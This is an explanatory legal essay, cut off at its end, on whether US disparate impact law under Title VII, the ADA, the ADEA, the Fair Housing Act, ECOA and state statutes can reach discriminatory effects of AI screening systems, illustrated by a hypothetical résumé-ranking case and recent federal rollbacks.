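# Can existing anti-discrimination law reach statistical harms caused by deployed AI systems?

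## Discrimination by effect and how an AI system can produce it

Disparate impact is a form of liability in United States anti-discrimination law for neutral practices that fall more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the intent behind them. A protected group shares a trait named in the relevant statute, such as race, sex, age over 40 or disability. Courts developed the claim in the 1970s for aptitude tests and diploma requirements. Employers, lenders and landlords now use AI systems to screen and score large numbers of people, which raises the question of whether the same claim covers the disparities these systems cause.

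Suppose a logistics company receives 8,000 applications for supervisor jobs at a warehouse, 6,000 from white applicants and 2,000 from Black applicants. It buys a résumé-ranking system that does not use race as an input, and interviews only the applicants ranked above a cutoff. The company is the deployer because it uses the system to deal with people, and the firm that supplied the system is the vendor. By the end of the year, 1,800 white applicants and 360 Black applicants have advanced, for selection rates of 30 percent and 18 percent. Nobody at either firm intended this disparity, and a recruiter reviewing any single rejected résumé would find nothing that pointed to race.

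In effect, the system applies one unwritten rule, the AI policy, to all 8,000 people. The gap between 30 and 18 percent is a policy-level disparity, a difference between groups that is visible only when many of the system's outputs are counted together.

Disparate treatment, the more familiar legal theory, covers intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected trait. An applicant who sued the logistics company on that theory would have to prove a discriminatory motive, and on these facts nobody had one. A disparate impact claim depends instead on the effect and the reason for it.

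### Griggs v. Duke Power

The claim comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Thirteen of the fourteen Black employees at the company's power station in Draper, North Carolina, had sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal statute on employment discrimination. Before the Act, the company had openly confined Black workers to its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the four other departments. In 1965 it dropped that restriction but required a high school diploma to transfer out of Labor. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests for a job outside Labor. A few months later it let existing employees without a diploma transfer if they passed a general intelligence test and a mechanical comprehension test.

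These requirements applied to everyone, but their effects differed sharply by race. In North Carolina in 1960, 34 percent of white men had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. In another case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, had found that 58 percent of white test-takers and 6 percent of Black test-takers passed a battery that included the same two tests. The Court cited both comparisons, although neither described Duke Power's workforce.

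The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose behind the requirements, and the Court of Appeals ruled for the company on that ground. The Supreme Court accepted that finding and noted, as evidence of good faith, that the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. It still reversed, without dissent, because Title VII reaches "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" and because the company could not connect its requirements to the work. Duke Power had adopted them without any meaningful study. A vice president testified only that they would generally improve the quality of the workforce, while white employees hired before the diploma rule kept performing well and winning promotions without a diploma. The Court allowed employers to keep using tests and stressed that they need not prefer less qualified applicants, but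 it required a test with a discriminatory effect to measure fitness for the particular job.

Like Duke Power's tests, the résumé system is neutral on its face and controls who gets through, and nobody adopted it to keep Black applicants out. But unlike the résumé system's applicants, Duke Power's workers could name the requirements that kept them out, and this difference causes much of the difficulty in AI cases.

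### Wards Cove and the three steps

*Griggs* made the employer justify its practice, but for the next eighteen years only case law determined who had to prove what. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court changed those rules in employers' favour by five votes to four. At the employers' salmon canneries in Alaska, Filipino and Alaska Native workers held most of the unskilled jobs on the cannery line, and white workers held most of the other jobs, nearly all of them better paid. A class of nonwhite workers blamed nepotism, a preference for rehiring, separate hiring channels and a lack of objective criteria. The appeals court had accepted the contrast between the two workforces as enough to require the employers to justify their practices.

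The majority rejected the comparison because many of the other jobs were skilled ones, such as accountant, boat captain and electrician, and the cannery workers did not represent the people qualified for them. It also ruled that plaintiffs must isolate the particular practice that causes a disparity, and that an imbalance "at the bottom line" is not enough. Under the ruling, the employer only has to produce some evidence of a business justification, while the burden of persuasion, the task of convincing the court, stays with the plaintiffs throughout. This decides close cases, because if the evidence on whether a ranking system predicts good work is evenly balanced, the side with the burden of persuasion loses. Justice Blackmun objected in dissent that the majority demanded practice-by-practice proof even where such proof was impossible.

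Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991. One of its stated purposes was to codify "business necessity" and "job related" as the U.S. Supreme Court had used those terms in *Griggs* and its other decisions before *Wards Cove*. The resulting provision is section 2000e-2(k) of title 42 of the U.S. Code, which appears in the EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*. It sets out three steps:

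1. The plaintiff proves that one identified practice of the employer produces a disparity between groups defined by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. This is the prima facie case, which a plaintiff must establish before the employer has to justify anything.
2. The employer proves that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists, meaning another available practice that meets the employer's legitimate need with a smaller disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

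Congress defined "demonstrates", the verb in the statute, to mean meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion. This definition undid the *Wards Cove* ruling on justification, so the employer now has to convince the court of its justification at the second step. For the third step, Congress referred courts to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the *Wards Cove* decision.

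Congress kept the requirement that plaintiffs identify a particular practice. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, emphasises this requirement and also argues, on constitutional grounds, for a much narrower reading of the whole disparate-impact claim. But under the 1991 text, if a plaintiff can show that the elements of a decision-making process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the entire process as one practice. The drafters had human hiring in mind, but the phrase describes a machine-learned ranking rather well. Title VII covers only employment, but other federal and state statutes allow versions of the claim in fields such as housing and credit.

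### How training produces a disparity

An AI system can advance Black applicants less often even when race is not among its inputs. The standard analysis of how this happens is *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014), by Solon Barocas, who studies fairness in machine learning, and the legal scholar Andrew Selbst. The California Law Review published the final version in 2016. Barocas and Selbst argued that programmers seldom choose such discrimination, and that it nearly always emerges from an algorithm's use without anyone intending it. They explained the process to the EEOC, using hiring examples, in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015).

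To build the résumé system, the vendor collects records of past applicants or employees. Each record has features, such as schools, job titles and home address, and a label, which is the outcome the system should predict. A training procedure searches for the combination of features that best separates the records with good labels from the rest. The model then scores new applicants on that combination. A disparity can enter at any point in this process.

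Discrimination by effect can enter before training starts, because someone has to define "good employee" as something measurable, such as months on the job, supervisors' ratings or sales. Barocas and Selbst pointed out that reasonable people will disagree about which definition is best, and that each can fall more or less heavily on a protected group. Suppose the logistics company chooses staying for at least a year, because turnover is expensive. If Black employees there have tended to leave sooner because supervisors treated them badly, the target is a poor one even if the data are accurate. A model that correctly predicts departures will give Black applicants lower scores because of how supervisors treated earlier employees.

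Many employers use their own past decisions as labels instead. If recruiters consistently turned away graduates of historically Black colleges, a model fitted to those decisions will rank such graduates low, since nothing in the records marks the rejections as mistakes. Performance ratings carry the same risk if managers underrated disabled workers who did the job as well as their colleagues, because the model is trained on those ratings as if they were accurate.

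The records may also contain few examples from some groups. A company that hired few Black supervisors has few examples of Black supervisors succeeding. This does the most damage when the signs of success differ between groups. In one of Barocas and Selbst's examples, a few older employees and many younger ones excel at a job, but the two groups have different credentials, so training gives weight mainly to the younger group's credentials. Coarse features cause a related error. A university's reputation is easy to read off a résumé but indicates little about job skills. Members of some protected groups attend well-known universities at lower rates, so a model that relies on reputation will overlook capable people from those groups more often. Better information might correct this, but the employer may not want to pay for it.

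A system trained on good labels and a full sample can still discriminate through proxies, which are inputs, or combinations of inputs, that carry information about a protected trait. According to the testimony, a company called Evolv built a tool to estimate how long employees would stay and found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, distance can also correlate with race. Evolv removed the factor for that reason, but other companies kept using it.

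The logistics company's system might advance 36 percent of applicants who live within fifteen miles of the warehouse and 6 percent of those who live farther away, with the same rates for both races at each distance. But 80 percent of the white applicants might live within fifteen miles, compared with only 40 percent of the Black applicants.

| Applicants | Advanced, within 15 miles | Advanced, farther away | Advanced in total |
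|---|---|---|---|
| White (6,000) | 1,728 of 4,800 | 72 of 1,200 | 1,800 (30%) |
| Black (2,000) | 288 of 800 | 72 of 1,200 | 360 (18%) |

A rule that takes no account of race produces the entire gap. Removing race from the data would change nothing, because it was never there. Cofone argues more generally in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* that blocking information about protected categories rarely protects people, since other information acts as a proxy. Removing the address might not help much either. A real system may use hundreds of inputs, and schools, past employers and gaps in a work history can together provide most of the information the address did.

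The strength of a legal claim depends partly on the source of the disparity. Barocas and Selbst divided models into those that are "not good enough", because of bad labels, thin samples or coarse features, and those that are "too good". A plaintiff can attack the first kind as inaccurate. The commuting rule is of the second kind and is harder to attack, because distance does predict turnover and the company can argue this at the second step. Barocas and Selbst therefore concluded that, unless someone can show the correlations to be spurious, Title VII would seem to permit data mining even where it reproduces historic prejudice. An employer could also choose such a proxy deliberately to hide an intent to exclude, which would be disparate treatment. According to the testimony, this is the lesser worry, because intentional discrimination is already so hard to prove that few employers would gain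 much from an expensive way of hiding it.

Deployment can entrench whatever disparity training produced. The logistics company learns how long people stay only if it hires them. It seldom hires applicants who live more than fifteen miles away, so the next round of training data will contain few of them, and even fewer who stayed for years and would count against the pattern. Retraining the system on recruiters' choices instead has a similar problem, because the recruiters chose from the system's own shortlist. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) includes such feedback loops in its introduction to the subject.

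### Why one rejected applicant cannot see it

A Black applicant whom the system ranks below the cutoff gets a form email that doesn't include the applicant's score, the cutoff or other applicants' results. The applicant may never learn that software did the ranking. If the applicant did get an explanation, it would probably be one that seems unrelated to race, such as a long commute.

Full statistics would not settle the individual case either. The system rejected 1,640 Black applicants, 240 more than it would have rejected at the white selection rate. That difference measures the disparity, but the totals do not identify which 240 applicants account for it. A reviewer of Barocas and Selbst's article observes in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, that anti-discrimination law and data mining share a concern with "how overall patterns emerge from individual acts". Disparate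 impact suits this harm because a plaintiff can establish a prima facie case from the practice and its effect on a group, without first showing why a particular résumé ranked low.

Someone still has to count how many people of each race a rule excludes. In *Griggs*, census data could stand in for company data because the rule was known to require a diploma and the government had counted diplomas by race. No public statistics show how often an unidentified combination of résumé features occurs among Black and white applicants. The civil rights lawyer Chiraag Bains, in a January 2026 report for the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology, adds that datasets and model designs are often trade secrets, or so complex that outsiders cannot tell what drives the outputs. The deployer and the vendor are better placed to do the count because they hold the applications and the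 scores, although they may never have recorded anyone's race. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue that, despite their opacity, algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove than human decision-makers do. An investigator can rerun a model with one input changed, which nobody can do with a hiring manager, but only after getting access to the model and its data.

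## Which federal and state laws cover unintended effects, and who can enforce them

Even with those counts, a rejected applicant needs a law that makes the effect itself unlawful, and a right to sue under it. Federal law has no single disparate impact statute. Congress wrote disparate impact claims into the statutes on employment and disability, and the U.S. Supreme Court found them in the statutes on age and housing. In credit and federally funded programmes, they have rested largely on agency regulations. These origins matter now because the federal government has set out to end use of these claims, and it can repeal a regulation much more easily than a statute.

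| Law | What it covers | Are effects enough? | Who can sue or enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Employment: race, color, religion, sex, national origin | Yes, under the 1991 text | Individuals, after a charge to the EEOC; the EEOC; the Justice Department against state and local governments |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Employment: age 40 and over | Yes for employees; courts disagree about applicants | Individuals, after a charge; the EEOC |
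| Americans with Disabilities Act, Title I | Employment: disability | Yes, under the text | As under Title VII |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing and home loans: race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status, national origin | Yes, under a 2015 Supreme Court decision | Individuals and organisations, directly; the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD); the Justice Department |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit: race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, receipt of public assistance | Disputed | Individuals, directly; the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and other regulators; the Justice Department |
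| Title VI | Federally funded programmes: race, color, national origin | Only under agency regulations | Individuals, for intentional discrimination only; the funding agencies |
| Section 1981 | Contracts, including employment: race | No | Individuals, directly |
| Equal Protection Clause | Government conduct | No | Individuals, directly |

### Executive Order 14281

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order's reasoning, in passages that the Department of Justice (2025) later quoted in a rule, is that if a difference in outcomes can lead to a ruinous lawsuit, businesses will consider race and balance their numbers by race to stay safe. Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing statutes and regulations that impose this liability.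 He also told the Attorney General to repeal or amend the Title VI regulations, and to report which other federal rules and which state laws impose disparate impact liability, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's summary of the order.

A president can decide what agencies enforce and which regulations they reconsider, but cannot amend a statute, overrule the Supreme Court or take away a private person's right to sue. Courts must still apply existing law until Congress or the Supreme Court changes it, as New England Biz Law Update's *Federal rollback of disparate-impact liability expands* notes. The order's effect on the law therefore ranges from slight to nearly total, depending on the field.

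### Title VII after the EEOC's withdrawal

Disparate-impact claims are most secure under Title VII, which applies to employers with at least fifteen employees. The statute itself bans disparate impact, so the ban will remain unless the Supreme Court strikes it down or Congress intervenes, as the law firm Jenner & Block observes in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?*.

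Before suing, an applicant must file a charge with the EEOC, usually within 180 days of the rejection, or within 300 days where a state agency also handles such complaints. The EEOC can investigate, try to settle the dispute and sue a private employer. If it dismisses the charge, or has not sued after 180 days, the applicant can obtain a "right to sue" letter and then has 90 days to file a lawsuit. An applicant who wins an impact case can get back pay and an order changing the practice, but not compensatory or punitive damages, which Congress reserved for intentional discrimination.

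The EEOC has largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims. A month after the executive order, it dropped its pending disparate-impact cases and cut off funding to state agencies that brought similar claims, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* (2026). In a September 2025 internal memo, the agency told staff to close all pending charges based solely on unintentional discrimination by the end of that month, with limited exceptions, and to send the workers right-to-sue letters by October 31. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) first reported the memo.

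One of those workers was Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver. She had filed a class-based charge alleging that Amazon denied drivers bathroom breaks and that this policy had a disparate impact by sex. The EEOC began to investigate but closed her charge on September 29. Cross sued the agency, arguing that Title VII entitled her to an investigation and an attempt at conciliation. On November 25, 2025, Judge Trevor McFadden dismissed the case because the closure had not caused her an injury that a court could recognise. He noted that she could still sue Amazon directly, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Cross v. U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission*. The ruling makes it hard for workers to force the EEOC to investigate, but it also confirms that they can go to court without the agency's agreement.

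The EEOC formalized the policy on June 4, 2026. In its *National Enforcement Plan* (2026), the agency acknowledges that Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to address disparate impact. But it argues that intentional discrimination is inherently worse and that its resources are limited, so it "will not commence, develop, or continue to pursue litigation" on impact claims. The plan remains in effect until a majority of the commissioners vote to change it, so a future commission could reverse it without Congress.

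The EEOC has also been removing its advice to employers. Its guidance on adverse impact in AI hiring tools is no longer on its website, where the National Law Review found only a landing page with broken links and a YouTube video. In October 2026 the commissioners voted to rescind the agency's 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). The White House has also received a proposal to rescind the EEOC's decades-old guidelines on hiring practices, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion attacking those guidelines does not have the force of law (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). None of these actions changes what a private plaintiff has to prove under the statute.

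EEOC enforcement changes who pays to prove a discrimination claim. An EEOC investigation costs the worker nothing, and the agency can demand an employer's records before anyone files a lawsuit. The agency can also sue even if the worker has signed an arbitration agreement, as the Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002). A private plaintiff who has agreed to individual arbitration usually cannot lead a class action. This is a serious obstacle to challenging an employer's use of AI, because the plaintiff must analyse thousands of other people's results, and one applicant's back pay will rarely cover the cost.

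### Disability and the "screen out" rule

The text of Title I of the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 covers unintended effects. An employer may not use tests or other selection criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out an individual with a disability", or a class of such individuals, unless it shows that the tests or criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Plaintiffs use the same EEOC process as under Title VII.

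This provision is unusual because it refers to "an individual." Suppose the logistics company's system marks down any applicant with an employment gap of more than six months, and one applicant spent fourteen months in cancer treatment. That applicant can argue that the criterion screened them out because of a disability, without comparing selection rates for disabled and non-disabled applicants. That comparison would often be impossible anyway, because few applicants disclose a disability and a single category would combine conditions that affect résumés very differently.

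The applicant still has to identify the criterion. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, a California case against a hiring software vendor, Judge Rita Lin dismissed a cancer survivor's disability claim in March 2026 because the complaint contained no facts showing how the software disadvantaged him or others with physical disabilities. She allowed a new complaint, which alleges that the software uses interruptions in employment, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment, according to HR Dive (2026).

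### Age, and whether applicants can sue

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects workers aged 40 and over. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), older police officers in Jackson, Mississippi, challenged a pay plan that gave proportionately larger raises to officers with less than five years' service. The Supreme Court held that the statute allows disparate impact claims, mainly because its wording matched the part of Title VII at issue in *Griggs*. The officers still lost because they had not identified a specific practice within the plan that caused the disparity, and because the city had the reasonable aim of bringing its junior officers' pay up to that of nearby forces.

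Age claims are harder to win than Title VII claims. An employer can defend a practice by showing that it was based on a reasonable factor other than age, a looser standard than business necessity. Because the relevant part of the 1991 Act did not cover the age statute, the Court also applied the *Wards Cove* rule that plaintiffs must isolate the practice they are challenging, with no exception for processes they cannot separate into parts.

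Age claims against AI hiring systems face a more basic problem, because most of the people these systems reject are applicants, and the provision behind *Smith* does not mention applicants. It forbids an employer "to limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in ways that deprive "any individual" of opportunities or harm "his status as an employee" because of age. In 1972 Congress added "or applicants for employment" to the matching provision in Title VII, but it never added those words to the age statute.

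Two federal appeals courts, each sitting with all its judges, have concluded that job applicants cannot bring an impact claim under this provision. In *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2016), the company had told recruiters to look for sales candidates two to three years out of college and to avoid those with eight to ten years in sales. Richard Villarreal applied at 49 and heard nothing. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, held that the provision protects only people who already work for the employer. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, agreed in *Kleber v. CareFusion Corp.* (2019). Dale Kleber, a 58-year-old lawyer, had applied for a job whose advertisement set a maximum of seven years' experience. The Supreme Court declined to hear either case.

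The opposing argument relies on the phrase "any individual", which is broader than "employee". The dissenting judges in *Kleber* added that *Griggs* had interpreted a nearly identical Title VII provision, which also did not mention applicants at the time. They also thought the majority's reading fit poorly with the statute's purpose, since Congress passed it largely because older people could not get hired. A federal trial court in northern California accepted the broader reading in 2017.

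Workday asked the same court to abandon that position. It relied partly on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The EEOC has long read the age statute to cover applicants, and Workday argued that the 2017 decision depended on deference to that reading and was no longer valid. On March 6, 2026, Lin rejected the argument. She wrote that the 2017 decision had not depended on deference, and that under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* courts may still give weight to an agency's view if they find it persuasive, as she found the EEOC's. She also rejected Workday's argument based on Congress's failed attempts to amend the statute to cover applicants, HR Dive reported.

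Lin's ruling helps plaintiffs, but it binds no other court, and an appeals court could side with the two circuits that have disagreed. The ruling would have less support if today's EEOC reversed its position, though courts applying *Skidmore* usually give a sudden change of view less weight than a consistent one. *Loper Bright* could also weaken *Smith* itself, because Justice Scalia cast the fifth vote for impact claims in deference to the EEOC. The Court said in *Loper Bright* that it was not overturning earlier decisions that relied on deference, so *Smith* remains binding, but a defendant could ask the justices to reconsider it.

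For now, a 55-year-old job applicant rejected by a résumé-ranking system in Chicago or Atlanta has no federal disparate-impact claim based on age. An applicant in San Francisco can at least get past a motion to dismiss. An employee passed over for promotion by the same system can bring that claim in any of the three cities.

### Housing

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers landlords, home sellers and mortgage lenders, among others. Its text does not mention disparate impact. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a Dallas non-profit argued that a state agency was approving too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black neighbourhoods and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Act allows disparate impact claims, but set limits on them, especially on causation. The majority relied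 on the Act's ban on actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling because of race, since this phrase describes a result and not a motive. It added that Congress had amended the Act in 1988 without overriding the nine appeals courts that already recognised such claims.

Someone denied an apartment because of a tenant-screening score can sue within two years without first going to an agency, and can recover compensatory and punitive damages. These terms are better than Title VII's. Many people instead go to private non-profit groups, which handle the vast majority of housing discrimination complaints, according to the *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* from the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a coalition of such groups. These groups depend partly on federal grants. Attempts to cut that funding forced some to close temporarily and most to reduce their services, and complaints to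 the groups and the Justice Department fell from 24,001 in 2024 to 20,805 in 2025. NFHA does not attribute the drop to a decline in discrimination.

HUD's regulation on disparate-impact claims has changed with each recent administration. HUD adopted a test for these claims in 2013 and revised it in 2020 in response to *Inclusive Communities*. A federal court blocked the revision before it took effect, and HUD restored the 2013 version in 2023. In January, HUD (2026) proposed deleting the regulation, arguing that case law keeps developing, that courts no longer defer to HUD's interpretation after *Loper Bright*, and that the subject is "best left to the courts".

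The deletion was still a proposal on August 10, when HUD (2026) published a supplement that would also remove impact liability from its Title VI regulations. The supplement reopened public comment for sixty days, but only on the new changes.

If HUD finishes the repeal, tenants and borrowers will keep their claim because *Inclusive Communities* interprets the Act, not the regulation. HUD itself said the January proposal would not affect any rights or obligations. *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman 2026) explains that courts would lose an official test for who has to prove what at each step. They could build a similar test from precedent, but different courts might place the burdens differently. That uncertainty would fall mostly on the plaintiffs who have to pay for the expert analysis.

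### Credit

Repealing a regulation can have a greater effect on credit than on housing, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers unintended effects. Regulation B, which implements the Act, recognised disparate impact for decades under the name "effects test". On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a rule removing the test from Regulation B, taking the position that the Act prohibits only intentional discrimination. The rule took effect on July 21.

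NFHA, the California group Rise Economy and two fair-lending compliance companies, BLDS and SolasAI, had already sued on May 27 in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Their suit was the first challenge to the rule by consumer advocacy organisations, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that the statute permits impact claims and that the CFPB had no power to remove them. They did not ask Judge Beryl Howell to suspend the rule while the case continues, so lenders now operate under the new version. The last brief is due on January 12, 2027, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the losing side to appeal.

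The CFPB has the stronger argument on the statute's wording. In both *Smith* and *Inclusive Communities*, the Court relied on phrases about consequences, such as "otherwise adversely affect". The credit statute has no such phrase and makes it unlawful for a creditor "to discriminate against any applicant" on a prohibited basis. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well rule against impact liability for that reason. The Act's history, however, favours the plaintiffs' side. Congressional committees endorsed an effects test modelled on *Griggs* when Congress broadened the Act in 1976, and Congress left the regulation in place through later amendments, including the one that gave the CFPB authority over it.

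Borrowers can sue directly under the Act, and the rule does not stop them from arguing that the statute still covers effects. However, another provision shields lenders from liability for anything they do in good faith in conformity with an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. Lenders could argue that this protects them for decisions they made after July 21, 2026, whatever Howell eventually decides. Mortgage applicants can avoid this problem by suing under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers home loans, but people seeking credit cards, car loans or small-business loans don't have that option.

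### Federally funded programmes and laws that require intent

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination based on race, color or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. It could apply to a police department that uses a grant to buy a system for assigning patrols, or a city agency that scores applications for housing assistance. But the Supreme Court reads the statute to prohibit only intentional discrimination. Liability for unintended effects came from regulations that agencies began issuing under the statute in 1964.

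In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), Martha Sandoval challenged Alabama's policy of giving its driver's licence test only in English, which kept many people born abroad from getting a licence. The Supreme Court assumed that the Title VI regulations on unintended effects were valid, but held by five votes to four that private individuals cannot sue to enforce them. Only the federal government could then enforce them, usually by investigating a recipient and threatening to withdraw its federal funding.

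On December 10, 2025, the Department of Justice deleted from its Title VI regulations a ban on "criteria or methods of administration" with discriminatory effects, along with related provisions. The change took effect that day and ended the department's power to enforce the ban against recipients of its own funding. The department argued that an agency cannot use a regulation to forbid what the statute permits. Several other agencies with their own Title VI regulations have begun to follow. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) describes new actions from the Transportation and Labor Departments. Title VI is the clearest example of a claim that the executive branch could remove by itself, since private plaintiffs had already lost it in *Sandoval* (2001). A later administration could try to restore the regulations, but courts would then have to decide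 whether Title VI permits them, which the Supreme Court left open in *Sandoval*.

Two other sources of rights require proof of intent. Section 1981, which dates from 1866, guarantees people of every race the same right to make contracts, including employment contracts. Plaintiffs like it because they can sue without first going to the EEOC and recover damages without a statutory cap. The Supreme Court limited it to intentional discrimination in *General Building Contractors Association v. Pennsylvania* (1982).

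The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which binds only governments, has the same limit. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Court held that a written test for District of Columbia police applicants was not unconstitutional merely because Black applicants failed it at roughly four times the rate of white applicants. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Court required proof that officials chose a policy at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it, so knowing about a disparity is not enough. If a city found a gap like the logistics company's in its own hiring software but kept using the software because it was cheap, it would probably not violate the Clause, though it could still be liable under Title VII.

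### State law

State statutes have become more important as federal agencies withdraw. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable and that they will keep enforcing them in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare (NFHA, 2026). Several states have also written rules for AI systems or for disparate impact generally.

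California has regulated automated-decision systems under its Fair Employment and Housing Act since October 1, 2025. The regulations define such a system as a computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit or helps a human make one. An employer may not use a system that discriminates against an applicant, an employee or a class of either. The regulations cover intentional discrimination and disparate impact, and expressly include proxies. The logistics company's system would fall within the definition even if a recruiter made every final choice. Workers can take their case to the state's Civil Rights Department or ask it for permission to sue, and they can seek damages that Title VII does not allow for unintended effects.

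State laws have geographical limits, which matter when a vendor sells software nationwide. In the *Workday* case, Judge Lin dismissed some of the California claims. According to HR Dive, the plaintiffs responded that at least one of them had applied for jobs in California and that Workday designs and controls its tools from its headquarters there.

In December 2025, New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted general rules on disparate impact that interpret the state's Law Against Discrimination. The rules cover employment and specifically discuss automated tools for employment decisions. They also cover housing and credit, so they can reach tenant-screening and loan-scoring systems. New York's legislature amended the state's Human Rights Law to make explicit that a neutral employment practice can be unlawful because of its effect, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate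 Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution* notes. The amendment has no special provision for AI and does not need one, because an AI system's ranking is an employment practice.

Illinois amended its Human Rights Act specifically to cover AI. House Bill 3773, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids employers to use AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" or to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. The zip code ban is directly relevant to the logistics company, but a court would have to decide whether it extends to distance from the warehouse.

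The Illinois law too refers to "employees", which leaves it unclear whether applicants are protected. But the same sentence covers recruitment and hiring, which would make little sense if they were not. If courts accept that reading, a 55-year-old applicant in Chicago will have a state claim over an AI system's effects that *Kleber* rules out under federal law. The applicant would first file a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights.

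Colorado's 2024 AI Act set a duty of care. HR Dive reported that the law, as it stood in March 2026, required employers that deploy high-risk AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination, and was due to take effect at the end of June. The 2024 act left enforcement to the state attorney general and gave individuals no right to sue. A deployer that tested its system and responded sensibly to the results might comply with this type of rule even if a disparity remained, whereas under a disparate impact statute it would still have to justify the disparity.

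Texas, by contrast, requires intent. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to show that intent. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act. The intent requirement applies only to violations of the act itself. Texas employers can still face disparate impact claims under Title VII and under the Texas Labor Code, which has a separate employment provision that closely follows Title VII.

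### Federal efforts to preempt state law

Two of Trump's executive orders target these state laws. Executive Order 14281 directs the Attorney General to identify state laws that impose disparate impact liability and consider whether federal law overrides them. A December 2025 order on state AI laws created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with those laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, on the theory that the ban might force AI models to produce false results to avoid affecting protected groups differently.

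Neither order can override a state statute by itself. Federal law preempts state law when Congress legislates to that effect or when an agency acts within the power Congress gave it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Title VII expressly preserves state anti-discrimination laws unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids, and the Fair Housing Act has a similar provision. To use Title VII's exception, the Justice Department would have to show that complying with a state disparate-impact rule forces employers to discriminate intentionally. That is hard to argue while Title VII contains an impact rule of its own. A federal law preempting state AI rules might override the Illinois and California provisions that mention AI but leave New York's amendment in place, because the amendment applies to every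 employment practice.

Funding conditions give the administration a quicker way to reduce state enforcement. HUD pays state and local agencies to handle fair housing complaints. A coalition of states led by California and Illinois has sued over HUD guidance that they allege bars those agencies from pursuing impact claims, even where state law expressly recognises them. The states want the court to strike down the guidance and permanently block it, according to the National Law Review. If HUD wins, tenants in those states will still have the right to sue over a screening system's effects, but an agency that takes HUD's money may no longer be able to bring the case for them.

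## Naming the AI system as the challenged practice and finding who answers for it

Under any of these laws, rejected applicants must identify the practice that excluded them and a defendant legally responsible for it. Both were obvious in *Griggs*, because Duke Power wrote and applied its own requirements. The logistics company bought its ranking system from a vendor, set the cutoff itself and left the final choice to recruiters. Its applicants could challenge the model, the cutoff, the recruiters' decisions or all three together, and could sue the company, the vendor or both.

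### The particular-practice rule and its exception

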